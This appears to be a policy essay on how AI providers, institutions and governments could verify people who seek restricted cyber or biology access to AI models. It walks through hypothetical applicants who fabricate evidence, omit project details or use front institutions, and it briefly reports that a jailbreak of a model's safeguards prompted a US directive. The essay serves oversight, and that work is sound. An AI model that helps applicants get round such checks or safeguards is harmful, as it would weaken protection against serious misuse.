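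| Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems | Authorization to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow; Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

An in-house team can prove it has a security program with the cybersecurity section of its company's latest annual report, a current certificate or audit report under a recognized standard, or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least 12 months. Operators of critical infrastructure can instead cite a security obligation in their sector, but they also need to show their listing in the sector's registry.

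An established testing firm needs only one credential. This can be accreditation from a scheme such as CREST, full membership in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a recent credit in CVE (the public catalog of software vulnerabilities), or status as an organization that assigns CVE numbers. Most of these require years of work or another body's assessment, so an impostor can't get them in a week. A single CVE credit is easier to get, since an attacker who is good at finding vulnerabilities could earn one.

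An attestation is the applicant's own statement, but Anthropic can enforce parts of it. In its developer console, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. If an organization exceeds the user limit for one of the upper tiers, all its workspaces lose the program's access until it is back within the limit. But background checks take place inside the applicant's firm, so Anthropic has only the firm's word for them unless it asks for records. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant login and no longer allows long-lived API keys.

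The background checks matter because Anthropic asks for verification details about the organization and the person applying, not about everyone who will use the model. After approval, an administrator can add other members of the team named in the application. OpenAI's enterprise customers may likewise undergo an organization check instead of individual identity checks. If someone at an approved firm misuses the model, the provider knows which firm to contact but may need the firm's records to find out who did it.

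Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently because applicants control the evidence they submit. An applicant can fabricate an entire screenshot or LinkedIn profile, and image generators can produce a convincing picture of a certificate at almost no cost. If Anthropic checks the certification body's own directory, a forger would have to get a false entry into that directory or break into its website. NIST applies the same principle to personal details by requiring identity services to compare them with the issuer's records or with a regulated source that can trace its information to those records. If no public link exists, Anthropic asks for the full, dated document.

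Anyone can link to a genuine directory entry, so an impostor can submit a real firm's accreditation page as easily as the firm can. Anthropic therefore tells applicants to make sure the name on their evidence matches the organization or person it is verifying. The match is convincing only if the provider has also confirmed the applicant's connection to that name, for example by writing to the contact address in the directory. Anthropic accepts an applicant's own website for some purposes, such as describing its testing services. The website can show a reviewer what the firm offers, but not whether anyone has bought it.

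### A small firm applies for Red Team Access

Suppose Calder Testing is two years old and has six testers. It has no accreditation and no CVE credits, which isn't surprising if all its work has been on clients' private systems. Pryce, its founder, applies for Red Team Access under the rules for smaller firms. She sends her passport, a live selfie, Calder's registration number, links to its services page and two testers' certification records, and a redacted statement of work from eight months ago.

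The passport and selfie are fairly strong evidence that Pryce exists and is the person applying, though a sophisticated fake could still get through. If the company register names her as a director, the reviewer can match that entry to the passport, and that match supports her claims to belong to Calder and to act on its behalf. If she were Calder's head of testing but not a director, the reviewer would have to rely on her company email address and administrator role.

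The evidence that Calder is a working testing firm is weaker. The register confirms its age, and an impostor without a company would have had to plan a year ahead or buy one that was already old enough. The certification records confirm that two people have passed demanding exams, but not that either of them works at Calder. Only the statement of work is evidence of paying clients, and it is the easiest document to invent. A language model can draft a plausible one in minutes, and the reviewer can't call the client because the name is blacked out. A client reference would be better evidence if the reviewer found the client's phone number independently, but Anthropic lets the applicant choose whether to send a reference or a statement of work.

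The promise that only the named team will use the access depends on Calder's attestations about its accounts, devices and staff. If Calder already meets the requirements for Defense Access, it can use that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest. Meeting every item on the list for Red Team Access doesn't guarantee approval.

None of Pryce's documents is about the water company. The statement of work may describe a job for another client that ended months ago. In-house and government teams have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the lists for testing firms don't include this requirement. Client work requires a second approval, for which Calder has to explain how its service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and name a company officer who signs off. The preparation list doesn't include a contract with any particular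 client. Calder could obtain both approvals with truthful answers before the water company had agreed to anything.

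## The case for checking the project as well

Like Calder's application, a biology application can contain good evidence about the applicant and none about the project. A professor with a genuine passport, a university post and twenty years of publications can apply on behalf of a vaccine project that doesn't exist. She can also describe a real project but leave out the half that a military sponsor is paying for. In the chikungunya case, the revealing fact was where the work would happen, not who the applicants appeared to be. Cases like these are the main reason to make the riskiest access depend on the work as well as the person doing it.

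A check on the person is most useful after something has gone wrong, when the provider needs to know whom to ban or sue. That may be enough if the damage is a breached server that its owner can rebuild, but it is much less adequate if the damage is an outbreak. Credentials are also an awkward filter for biology, because a trained virologist passes a credential check more easily than an amateur and could do more harm with a dangerous answer. If the provider also asks about the project, a dishonest virologist has to invent a funder or a protocol, or get a colleague to lie for her, and each step gives a reviewer another chance to notice the deception.

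### Why a plan is harder to verify than a person

A provider can check a passport against its issuer's records. A research plan has no issuer, so a reviewer can only look for signs that other people have taken it seriously, such as funding or a committee's approval.

Those signs concern planned work, and plans can change, as they did with the venom atlas. A biologist who honestly says in January that they plan to study one protein may be studying another by March. A dishonest applicant who meant to study the second protein all along would leave the same records in January.

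Secrecy about clients or unpublished ideas makes the problem worse, because it leaves the reviewer with only the applicant's account. Some kinds of secrecy are more suspicious than others, though. US government guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA lists unusual confidentiality as a warning sign, especially about the material's final destination or the destruction of transaction records. A scientist has ordinary reasons to keep a method secret from rivals, but fewer reasons to refuse to tell a reviewer who will receive the results.

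The hardest declarations to check are true but incomplete. Suppose a lab says it is studying how a virus attaches to lung cells to find a drug that blocks the attachment. This is true, but the lab doesn't mention that it also plans to collect the mutations that make the virus attach more strongly. A reviewer who compares the declaration with the lab's grant, website and publications will find no contradiction. The reviewer may discover the omission only by asking a specific question, such as what the lab will do with any variants that attach more strongly.

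### Four risk levels for biological AI tools

In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which proposes a way to decide who should get which tools. It covers specialized models trained on biological data that predict or design things like proteins. The framework would sort these tools into four risk levels and set different rules for downloading a model and for using it through a hosted service, where it stays on the developer's computers.

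| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use the hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Models proteins or genomes across many forms of life, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
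| 4, high | Learns from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on how variants behave | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

A hosted tool follows the same rules as a downloadable tool one level lower. Someone who downloads a complete model can strip out its safeguards, train it further and pass it on, and the developer can't get it back. A developer who hosts the model can watch for unusual use and close an account.

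Each stricter access requirement adds checks to the previous ones. If the user must be identifiable and legitimate, the developer checks an email address or phone number automatically and looks for a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. If the user must also have a reason for access, the developer calls them or inspects a government ID, and looks for publications, conference talks or an employer with a relevant mission. The user should also complete training on preventing misuse, if a course exists. The developer looks for evidence about the work itself only if the user must have a specific project. It then reviews grant or other funding documents, checks whether the institution supports or oversees the project, and contacts a second person there who knows the plans.

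A dishonest applicant can prepare a document more easily than a second contact, since the reviewer can ask the contact about things that aren't in the application. But the reviewer has to find that contact independently, because an applicant who supplies a colleague's phone number could just as easily supply an accomplice's. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a criminal case over the alleged smuggling of AI servers to China, in which one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm when inspectors came to see the equipment.

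Taken literally, the NTI proposal gives only limited support for project checks in OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs. Both companies host their models, and Carter and Butchello require a specific project only from people who want to download a tool at the highest level. For hosted tools at that level they require a reason, but the checks they list for it mostly concern the applicant's identity and scientific background, so a real virologist with a false project would pass them.

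But Carter and Butchello offer their checks as examples, and a provider of general models could reasonably be stricter. Their case for lighter rules on hosted tools depends on the host being able to step in later. OpenAI can close an account, but it can't take back an answer the user has already copied. If one answer could do serious harm, the provider's last chance to prevent it is at approval, as with a downloaded model.

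The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, plans to use similar tiers for an AI platform that is still at an early stage. Carter and Olsen write in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that users of higher-risk capabilities will face stricter verification. Carter is also the lead author of the NTI proposal, so CEPI's plan isn't independent support for it.

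### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ask about the work

OpenAI's biology terms limit customers to "approved use cases", which are beneficial research activities that the customer's institution has authorized and that the approved application describes. OpenAI's examples include vaccine development, genomics, regulatory work and supervised teaching. Each is a type of work, so one approval can cover many projects. A narrower description in the application lets OpenAI say more clearly later that a particular project falls outside it.

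OpenAI also requires that the research purpose fit the institution's mission. A reviewer can check this without the applicant's help, for example by looking on a university's website for a virology department. This check would catch a marketing agency that wants help with toxins, but it does little to detect a false project at a vaccine institute, because almost any work on viruses fits the institute's mission. OpenAI's published requirements don't include a grant, an approved protocol or a contract. OpenAI can request further documents before approval and at any time during the access period, so a reviewer could carry out all the project checks in the NTI proposal or none of them.

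OpenAI relies more on the institution for GPT‑Rosalind, its specialized life-science model. *Request access*, the application form for the model's research preview, called for research with clear public benefit, a designated person accountable for safety, and access only for individuals with "a defined, approved need". The preview has since ended, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind* announced in September 2026 that eligible organizations worldwide could get the model. Under the preview's conditions, OpenAI judged the institution, and the institution judged whether a scientist needed the model. A department head probably knows more about that scientist's work than anyone at OpenAI, but if the institution approves every request, nobody has checked the project.

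Anthropic's cyber program divides work by whose systems are involved. Internal use covers an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, along with bug bounty research done independently and within the bounty program's rules. External use covers security work for customers, or on a product they use. Approval for a tier covers internal use only.

This is a sensible place to draw the line. A bank's own red team can get permission to test the bank from its employer, which is also the applicant, but Calder needs permission from the water company, which takes no part in Calder's application and may not know it exists.

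Anthropic doesn't apply the distinction consistently. It asks in-house and government teams to confirm that each test is authorized in advance, but it doesn't ask this of testing firms, which could more easily claim permission falsely. Anthropic could ask firms to keep a signed authorization for every job, naming the systems, the dates and the person who agreed. It could then inspect a few at random, which would be less work than reviewing every contract. A firm that invents clients would have to keep forging documents.

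Google DeepMind proposed a procedure closer to academic review in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The developer first works out how people could misuse a dual-use capability, then weighs the risks and benefits to decide which uses justify access. Applicants then submit a statement of intended use, and the developer judges whether it fits the policy. This step follows the practice at many universities, where scientists submit plans for dual-use research to an institutional committee.

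The order of these steps helps because a reviewer without a policy has nothing to compare the statement with and may simply reward good writing. The comparison with university committees is less convincing. Committee members work at the same institution as the scientist and can visit the laboratory or ask a colleague, whereas an AI company has only the statement and whatever documents it requests. The proposal therefore includes later checks on whether a user's queries match the stated intention.

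### Follow-up questions from gene synthesis companies

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them. Most orders are harmless, but a few resemble the genes of a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and the company then has to find out why the customer wants them.

Project checks are older than AI access programs. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) describes US guidance from 2010 under which companies ask follow-up questions about suspicious orders to assess whether the customer is authorized to use the sequence and whether the end use is legitimate. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, require a written description of the intended use when a customer orders a sequence from a regulated pathogen or toxin. According to Battelle's *What are the Components of an Effective Biosecurity Customer Screening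 Protocol?*, they then check whether that use is consistent with the customer's organization.

The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023) gives the fullest account of which answers should satisfy a company. A record that the institution has reviewed and approved the project may be enough by itself. So may proof that the recipient is registered with the federal program for the most dangerous pathogens, although this is evidence about the recipient, not the experiment. A publication history is weaker and should be combined with other evidence, such as a research plan. The company puts the order on hold while it waits for answers. If they don't resolve its concerns, it should refuse the order and contact the FBI.

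In one of the guide's invented cases, an amateur biologist orders hundreds of short DNA pieces for delivery to her home. None is worrying alone, but together they would form two long stretches of a gene from plum pox virus, which infects fruit trees. She says she didn't know this and is studying how to store data in DNA. The company offers to send everything except the pieces that match the virus. She replies with a research plan, several published papers on data storage and a newspaper clipping about a synthetic biology event, and the company fills the whole order.

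Offering a partial order is a clever test. Customers who don't care about the viral sequence lose little by accepting, so a refusal suggests the sequence matters to them. An AI provider could similarly offer a lower tier and ask which task would fail on it. But the papers that settle the case are less persuasive than HHS suggests. They show that the customer works on data storage, but they don't explain why her data spells out part of a viral gene. Each position in DNA holds one of four letters, so a match of more than 200 letters would almost never happen by chance. Asking where the sequences came from would have been better than asking about her research record.

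Gene synthesis companies have an advantage over AI providers because they know exactly what the customer will receive. An AI provider approves months of questions that the user hasn't written yet. Google DeepMind's proposal mentions a design that would narrow this difference. In that design, many people can use the model, and software checks whether a user has passed review only when they try to reach a dual-use capability. A provider could also ask a follow-up question about the particular request at that point.

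Even fairly basic checks cost money. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) summarizes a study by Acelas and colleagues, who estimated that manual screening cost $14.04 per customer at a wage of $54 an hour. That is about 16 minutes spent checking affiliations, email domains, sanctions lists and relevant publications or patents. Reading a grant and calling a colleague would take longer. The cost fell to $1.18 when AI gathered the information and a person reviewed it, but the AI searched public sources, which seldom describe unpublished projects. Gene synthesis companies keep the total cost down by asking only about orders that trigger a match. Researchers have tested how well the companies do this by placing deceptive orders.

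### Comparing the declared use with the customer's business

A provider can also ask whether the project makes sense for the organization that declares it. Avellar and Grunewald propose this check for exports of advanced AI chips, which the United States restricts. The customer declares its line of business, its planned computing work and where it will do that work. An auditor compares the declaration with company registers, annual reports and financial statements. If everything fits, the seller files a form confirming this with the US export control agency. A mismatch, such as a small biology lab using an enormous amount of computing power, would prompt further questions.

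The check takes little work and doesn't intrude much, because most of the records are public. It works well against careless lies. In another of HHS's invented cases, someone orders a machine for making DNA to a residential address that turns out to house a construction and remodeling business, then becomes evasive about the research. A reviewer needs no expertise in biology to see the problem.

Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless rate the check's effectiveness as low, the bottom of their three grades, because a sophisticated buyer can set up or buy a front company whose business would explain the order. They recommend the check for customers in lower-risk places, or as one of several checks. OpenAI's mission requirement involves much the same comparison, and a real virology lab could pass it with a false virology project, without needing a front company.

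### One biology application in two versions

In a hypothetical case, Dorothy Kemp, a virologist at Harwick University, applies for restricted biology access. She wants to predict which mutations would let a dangerous strain of avian influenza escape existing antibodies, so that vaccine developers can prepare. Her application requests access for three users for two years and covers only computer work.

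In the honest version, the work Kemp has declared is the whole project. In the false version, she does that work but has also privately agreed to send the most effective mutations to a company that intends to build them into live virus. She hasn't told Harwick, and the company isn't in the application.

Most of the checks give the same result for both versions. Influenza research fits Harwick's mission and Kemp's field. She has an institutional email address, a long publication record and a plausible reason, so she would also meet the NTI requirements for a hosted tool at the highest level. The provider can distinguish the two versions only if it asks for evidence about the work.

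| Evidence | What it confirms | What still depends on Kemp's word | Useful follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport and university email | Kemp exists and controls a Harwick mailbox | The access is for university work | To her department: do you know about this application? |
| Publications | She has studied influenza before | The new project continues that research | Which earlier result led to this project? |
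| Grant award, confirmed with the funder | A funder agreed to pay for the project it describes | She will use the model for that project, and no one else is paying | Which part of the grant needs restricted access, and who else supports the work? |
| Biosafety committee approval | The committee reviewed particular experiments | No other experiments will follow from the predictions | Will anyone build these variants, and where? |
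| Call to a colleague | The colleague knows a project that matches the description | The colleague knows all of it | Who will receive the list of mutations? |

The reviewer should read more than the grant's title. If the funder paid Kemp to sequence stored samples from wild birds, the award is genuine but doesn't explain why she needs to predict escape mutations. The reviewer should ask for the page that describes the task and compare its date with that of the access application. Kemp may have an innocent reason for lacking a biosafety approval, since a committee that reviews laboratory experiments might never see a project that consists only of computer predictions.

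The question most likely to distinguish the honest Kemp from the dishonest one is who will receive the mutations and whether anyone will build them. The honest Kemp can name her vaccine partners, and the reviewer can write to them. If she says nobody will build the variants, the provider can add that limit to her approved use. The dishonest Kemp has to disclose the company or put a specific lie in writing. Some people who would leave out an awkward fact will not lie about it when asked directly, and a written lie is easier to prove later than an omission.

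If she does lie, calling her colleague won't expose the lie. He will sincerely confirm the university project, because it is the only one he has heard of. The grant and the committee's records are genuine and will match his account, but they don't concern the private agreement.

A later check might still catch the company, which would probably have to order DNA to build the variants. A supplier that screens orders could recognize the influenza sequence and ask for proof that an institution had approved the experiment. But the company could look for a supplier that doesn't ask. *Competitive Compliance* (February 2026), from the US policy group ARI, reported that the United States had no universal screening requirement and cited an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened.

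## The case for letting an institution or a government vouch

Vouching means that a third party states that an applicant or project is legitimate and takes some responsibility for being right. The case for it is that institutions and governments already know, or can find out, things that an AI provider would struggle to learn. For Dorothy Kemp's influenza work, her head of department knows which projects she spends her time on, and her funder has read her research plan and receives her progress reports. A government could compel the company she has a private agreement with to hand over its records, which no provider can do.

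| Who could vouch | What they can find out | What they could miss | Why they might approve too easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp's university | Whether she works there and what her lab does | Her private agreement with the company | Her research brings in grants and publications |
| Kemp's funder | What it is paying for, and whether her reports match the plan | Work that somebody else pays for | It has already backed the project |
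| The water company, for Calder Testing | Whether it ordered a test, of which systems and when | Tests that Calder runs on other systems | It wants its own test finished on time |
| A government | Criminal records, company ownership, intelligence reports | Plans that appear in no record | The work may serve its own military |

Who should vouch depends on the claim. If Joan Pryce founded Calder, a letter from Calder would in effect be from her, so the water company is the one to ask. Kemp's university is a better source, but only for work it knows about.

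### Applying through the home institution

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose that research institutions vouch for users of AI tools that design proteins or predict their structure. They argue that nobody can yet reliably predict from a biological sequence whether it is dangerous, so the provider should judge whether to trust the user. They also argue that research institutions are better placed than the provider to judge this, because they already hire, train and supervise scientists.

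A researcher would apply to their home institution instead of the provider. The institution would confirm the researcher's identity and role, judge whether the proposed use is legitimate, and endorse the request. The provider would keep a list of institutions whose endorsements it accepts. To choose them, it might consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee, receives federal research money that comes with oversight, and has followed the rules in the past. Many institutions could qualify to endorse access to a small protein model. For a model that can design whole genomes, the provider might accept only institutions with proven oversight and a clear need.

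The list could include hospitals, nonprofit institutes, government laboratories and company research divisions as well as universities. An institution could also sponsor an outsider, such as a visiting scholar or independent researcher. The institution would submit the request, vet the person and project, and take responsibility for supervising the work.

Providers would turn away anyone convicted under biological weapons laws or named on the US government's lists of sanctioned persons, foreign terrorist organizations and restricted foreign entities, even if their institution vouched for them. These criteria let the provider apply a definite rule instead of judging someone's character.

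Penalties make an endorsement more than a reference letter. A user who misrepresents their work loses access, and an institution that repeatedly endorses problem users or fails to deal with misconduct can lose access for all its researchers. Feldman and colleagues also want providers to share a registry of the people and institutions they have excluded, so that someone banned by one provider can't simply move to another.

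Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution, but reply that banks have learned to detect owners who hide behind complicated company structures. This addresses only part of the problem, because a state can also use an existing laboratory. Biopreparat had real institutes and thousands of real scientists, and a director there could have endorsed all of them.

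They also concede that the system doesn't solve the insider problem. Someone with a real job can do legitimate work while slowly collecting knowledge for a harmful purpose, and the proposal relies on later monitoring to catch this. The dishonest Kemp is such an insider. Harwick would endorse her in good faith, and its endorsement might make the provider less likely to ask who will receive the mutations.

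The proposal also suits some products better than others. Feldman and colleagues accept that the public has many legitimate uses for general language models, but say that people without an institution have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic pathogen. A provider could therefore require endorsement for relaxed biology safeguards but not for ordinary use. The proposal suits cybersecurity less well, because many competent bug bounty hunters and open-source maintainers have no institution to vouch for them.

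### Whether universities would check

Feldman and colleagues expect the system to add little work, since researchers already get approvals for grants and laboratory protocols, but they offer no trial of it as evidence. Universities have some of the necessary staff because they already check partners and visitors against government lists to comply with export rules. The government can penalize them for failures. An office that does these checks could also check names for an AI provider.

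Judging projects would take much longer. Suppose 200 biologists at Harwick apply in a year. At an hour per application, one person could review them all in five weeks. If the reviewer also reads the grant and calls a collaborator, and each application takes five hours, the total is 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. A large university could hire someone. A small college might give the job to the person who already handles ethics forms and laboratory safety, and that person could easily end up signing applications without checking them.

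The university benefits from the research and pays for the checking, so it has reason to approve quickly. The threat of losing access for everyone gives it a reason to check carefully before approval, but afterward could encourage a cover-up. If a department discovers that one of its members has misused a model and reports it to the provider, all their colleagues could lose access. A provider could reduce this temptation by treating misuse more leniently when the institution reports it promptly than when the provider finds it.

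A university that sponsors an outsider takes on risk and may get nothing in return. An institution's refusal to sponsor someone is a weak sign of risk, although Feldman and colleagues suggest it is a useful one. The university may have refused because its lawyers wanted to avoid liability or because nobody had time to read the request.

Being close to the applicant doesn't guarantee that an institution gets honest answers, either. In Keith-Spiegel and Koocher's survey, some researchers admitted to deceiving ethics boards, the kind of body that Feldman and colleagues want providers to rely on.

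Still, vouching would help some of the people current programs leave out. The virologist in Taiwan works at a university that can't afford an institutional account, but the university could presumably write a letter confirming the virologist's post and describing the project. A provider that accepted the letter would not be making verification depend on the university buying an account.

### The Select Agent Program

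The United States has used both institutional and government checks for more than twenty years to control access to dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run this system, the Federal Select Agent Program, which Feldman and colleagues cite as a model.

The government decides which materials to list and which people may never handle them. A laboratory that wants to keep a listed pathogen must register and name a responsible official, who has the authority to make the laboratory follow the rules. The laboratory decides which of its staff need access, controls the rooms and keeps the records. But no one gets access until the FBI has completed a security risk assessment of that person and the program has approved them.

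For the assessment, a scientist submits personal details and fingerprints, and the FBI searches criminal, immigration, terrorism and other records for grounds on which federal law restricts access. These include a felony conviction or pending felony charge, flight from justice, unlawful drug use, a past commitment to a mental institution, a dishonorable discharge and unlawful presence in the country. The FBI also looks for suspected involvement in terrorism and signs that the person is an agent of a foreign power. Approval lasts at most three years.

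None of this tests whether the scientist's project is what they say it is. The assessment would turn up an old felony conviction but not Kemp's private agreement, unless an investigator already suspected her. Under other parts of the program, laboratories describe their work when they register, and they need federal approval before certain experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors rely on. Those reviewers assess the danger of the experiment as the laboratory describes it.

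The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, show how serious the insider problem can be. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent them. He was a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, with a security clearance and a long record of legitimate anthrax research. He died before any trial, and a National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. Congress introduced the individual assessments after the attacks.

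An AI provider could copy the division of labor closely. The institution would name an official who answers for its users, the government would check individuals against records that companies can't see, and the provider would decide what each group may do with the model. Feldman and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for the riskiest biological models, in which an agency such as the Department of Energy would vet researchers. They call this their most difficult option because it would need money, staff and a lasting organization.

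Inspectors in the pathogen program can visit a registered room and compare the pathogens in its freezer with the inventory. This advantage would be hard to copy in an AI access program. The responsible official at an AI customer would know who had a login but would have much more trouble finding out where the model's answers went, because they can leave the building on a phone.

### Article 40 and the vetted researcher

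The European Union gives a public authority a larger role in judging research, although the law concerns access to data, not AI models. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher might want to study how a platform's recommendations spread material about self-harm. The law doesn't let the platform choose the researchers, because it might want to keep such findings from coming out.

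The decision belongs to the digital services coordinator, a national regulator, in the country where the platform has its EU base. Researchers may also apply through the coordinator in their own country, which makes a first assessment and passes it on. To become a "vetted researcher" for a particular project, an applicant has to show that they:

- are affiliated with a research organization;
- are independent of commercial interests;
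- have disclosed who funds the research;
- can keep the data secure and confidential;
- need the data they ask for, for the period they ask for;
- will use it to study systemic risks in the EU, or the measures platforms take against them;
- will publish the results free of charge.

If the coordinator agrees, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change. It can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, so it can't object to the research question.

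Several of these conditions would suit biology access. The funding rule would force the dishonest Kemp to name the company or lie to a regulator. Approval for one project is also much narrower than approval for "vaccine development". The publication rule is less suitable. It lets others see what came of the data, but a provider shouldn't want every virologist to publish a list of the most dangerous mutations.

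The coordinator still works largely from documents, as a company's reviewer does. It can end a researcher's access if an investigation shows that they no longer meet the conditions, but it must let them respond first.

The procedure has a short record. The European Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and they took effect on October 29. A coordinator may take up to 80 working days to decide, so the earliest applicants could have waited until late February 2026. Much of the work falls to the Irish coordinator, because Meta, Google, TikTok and X all have their EU bases in Ireland.

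A public authority can decide who should get access and still have to force the company to provide it. Article 40 separately requires platforms to let qualifying researchers use data that is already public, without a coordinator's approval. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. AI providers may be more cooperative than platforms, since approved applicants are also their customers.

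### How far governments take part in AI access

The clearest government role in a trusted access program is in Anthropic's highest cyber tier, Specialized Access, where the US government takes part in reviews. It can plausibly help confirm that an applicant is authorized to test critical systems. It may regulate the operator, employ the testers or know that a foreign intelligence service owns the firm. But Anthropic's description of the tier doesn't specify which agency takes part, what it examines or who decides if it and Anthropic disagree.

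The government became involved in a different way on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as a voluntary framework. Developers may ask the government whether a new model crosses a classified threshold for cyber capability, give the government up to 30 days of access to the model before release, and work with it to select "trusted partners" for early access. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

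Ten days later the government used a different power, export control. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a directive ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that Anthropic could give a foreign national access only with US permission.

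The letter gave no specific reasons. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a jailbreak. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon.

Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organizations, and on June 30 lifted the controls on both models. In less than three weeks, the basis for access had changed from the company's decision to a ban by nationality, then to a list of approved organizations, and then back to the company's decision.

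OpenAI accepted a similar list without being ordered to. At the government's request, it first released GPT‑5.6 only to a small group of partners, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that OpenAI gave the authorities the partners' details. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which cites The Information. About 20 partners had the model before the Commerce Department cleared a wide release in early July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*).

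Accounts of the government's role conflict. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reprints a July CNBC report, cites two people who said the administration now dictated which companies got the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both could be literally true if officials make requests that companies don't feel free to refuse.

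These episodes are evidence that a government can control who gets a model, but not that it can tell an honest applicant from a dishonest one. The June directive involved no review of anyone's project. The partner lists covered brief previews for a few organizations, and nobody has published the criteria for choosing those organizations. Choosing a few organizations is also a different task from checking thousands of small testing firms and university laboratories.

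### Nationality, political discretion and appeal

An applicant's nationality reveals very little about their project. The June directive would have excluded a Canadian engineer on Anthropic's own safety team but admitted an American who planned to sell what they learned. Nationality is still a tempting test because it is one of the few facts about an applicant that a document can settle. A government may also have good reason to fear that another state will pressure its own citizens abroad.

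The rule was also hard to apply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that requests can reach a model through a customer's internal tools and automated agents, as well as through direct logins. Anthropic's cyber program wouldn't have solved this, because it verifies the person who applies but not every colleague who later uses the access.

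The Select Agent Program has a narrower rule. It bars foreigners by nationality only if they come from a country the State Department has designated as a sponsor of terrorism, and even then it exempts permanent residents. It also bars people who are in the country unlawfully. A German microbiologist goes through the same FBI assessment as an American one. AI programs could do the same, although the FBI will have fewer records on someone who has never lived in the United States. The scientist's own government could supply the missing information, as long as that government isn't sponsoring a weapons program.

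Somebody has to pick the customers, and a company has its own conflicts of interest when it decides whether to approve a large customer or a competitor. Altman objects to the government doing it. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that he called safety testing a good idea but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." He has a commercial interest in saying so.

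That reply would be more persuasive if the government's criteria were public, because nobody can tell whether officials have applied a rule fairly without seeing it. In August, officials finalized the framework under the June order, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House hadn't released it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it was still secret in mid-October and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

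Anthropic's history with the administration illustrates the concern. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe how the president told agencies in February to stop using the company's products, after Anthropic had sought to keep its models out of mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department also labeled the company a supply-chain risk. No published evidence shows that this dispute caused the June directive. But a government shouldn't be able to decide, without explanation, who may become a customer of a provider it is fighting in court.

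The same litigation supports government involvement, because it shows that public bodies have to defend their decisions under rules that don't bind a private company. Anthropic sued, and Harris and Cho describe the results as mixed. One court permanently barred a designation because it violated the Constitution and proper procedure, but appeals judges let a second one stand. An applicant whom Anthropic removes from its cyber program has much weaker grounds for a challenge, because Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

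A right to sue isn't much use to Calder, a six-person testing firm with a contract that starts on Monday. Anthropic got the June controls lifted in 18 days, with a co-founder negotiating directly with the commerce secretary. Calder couldn't negotiate like that, so it would need a written reason, a deadline and a fresh review by someone else. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each provider, which is a serious gap in a system with a shared exclusion registry, because one provider's mistake could shut a scientist out of every tool.

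Governments can reply that some reasons must stay secret, since telling an applicant why they failed might expose an informant. That justifies withholding the evidence only from the applicant. A reviewer with a security clearance could still read the file and overturn a bad decision without repeating what was in it. Many errors could be corrected without such a reviewer. For example, if the FBI has confused an applicant with somebody who shares their name, fingerprints can show that they are different people.

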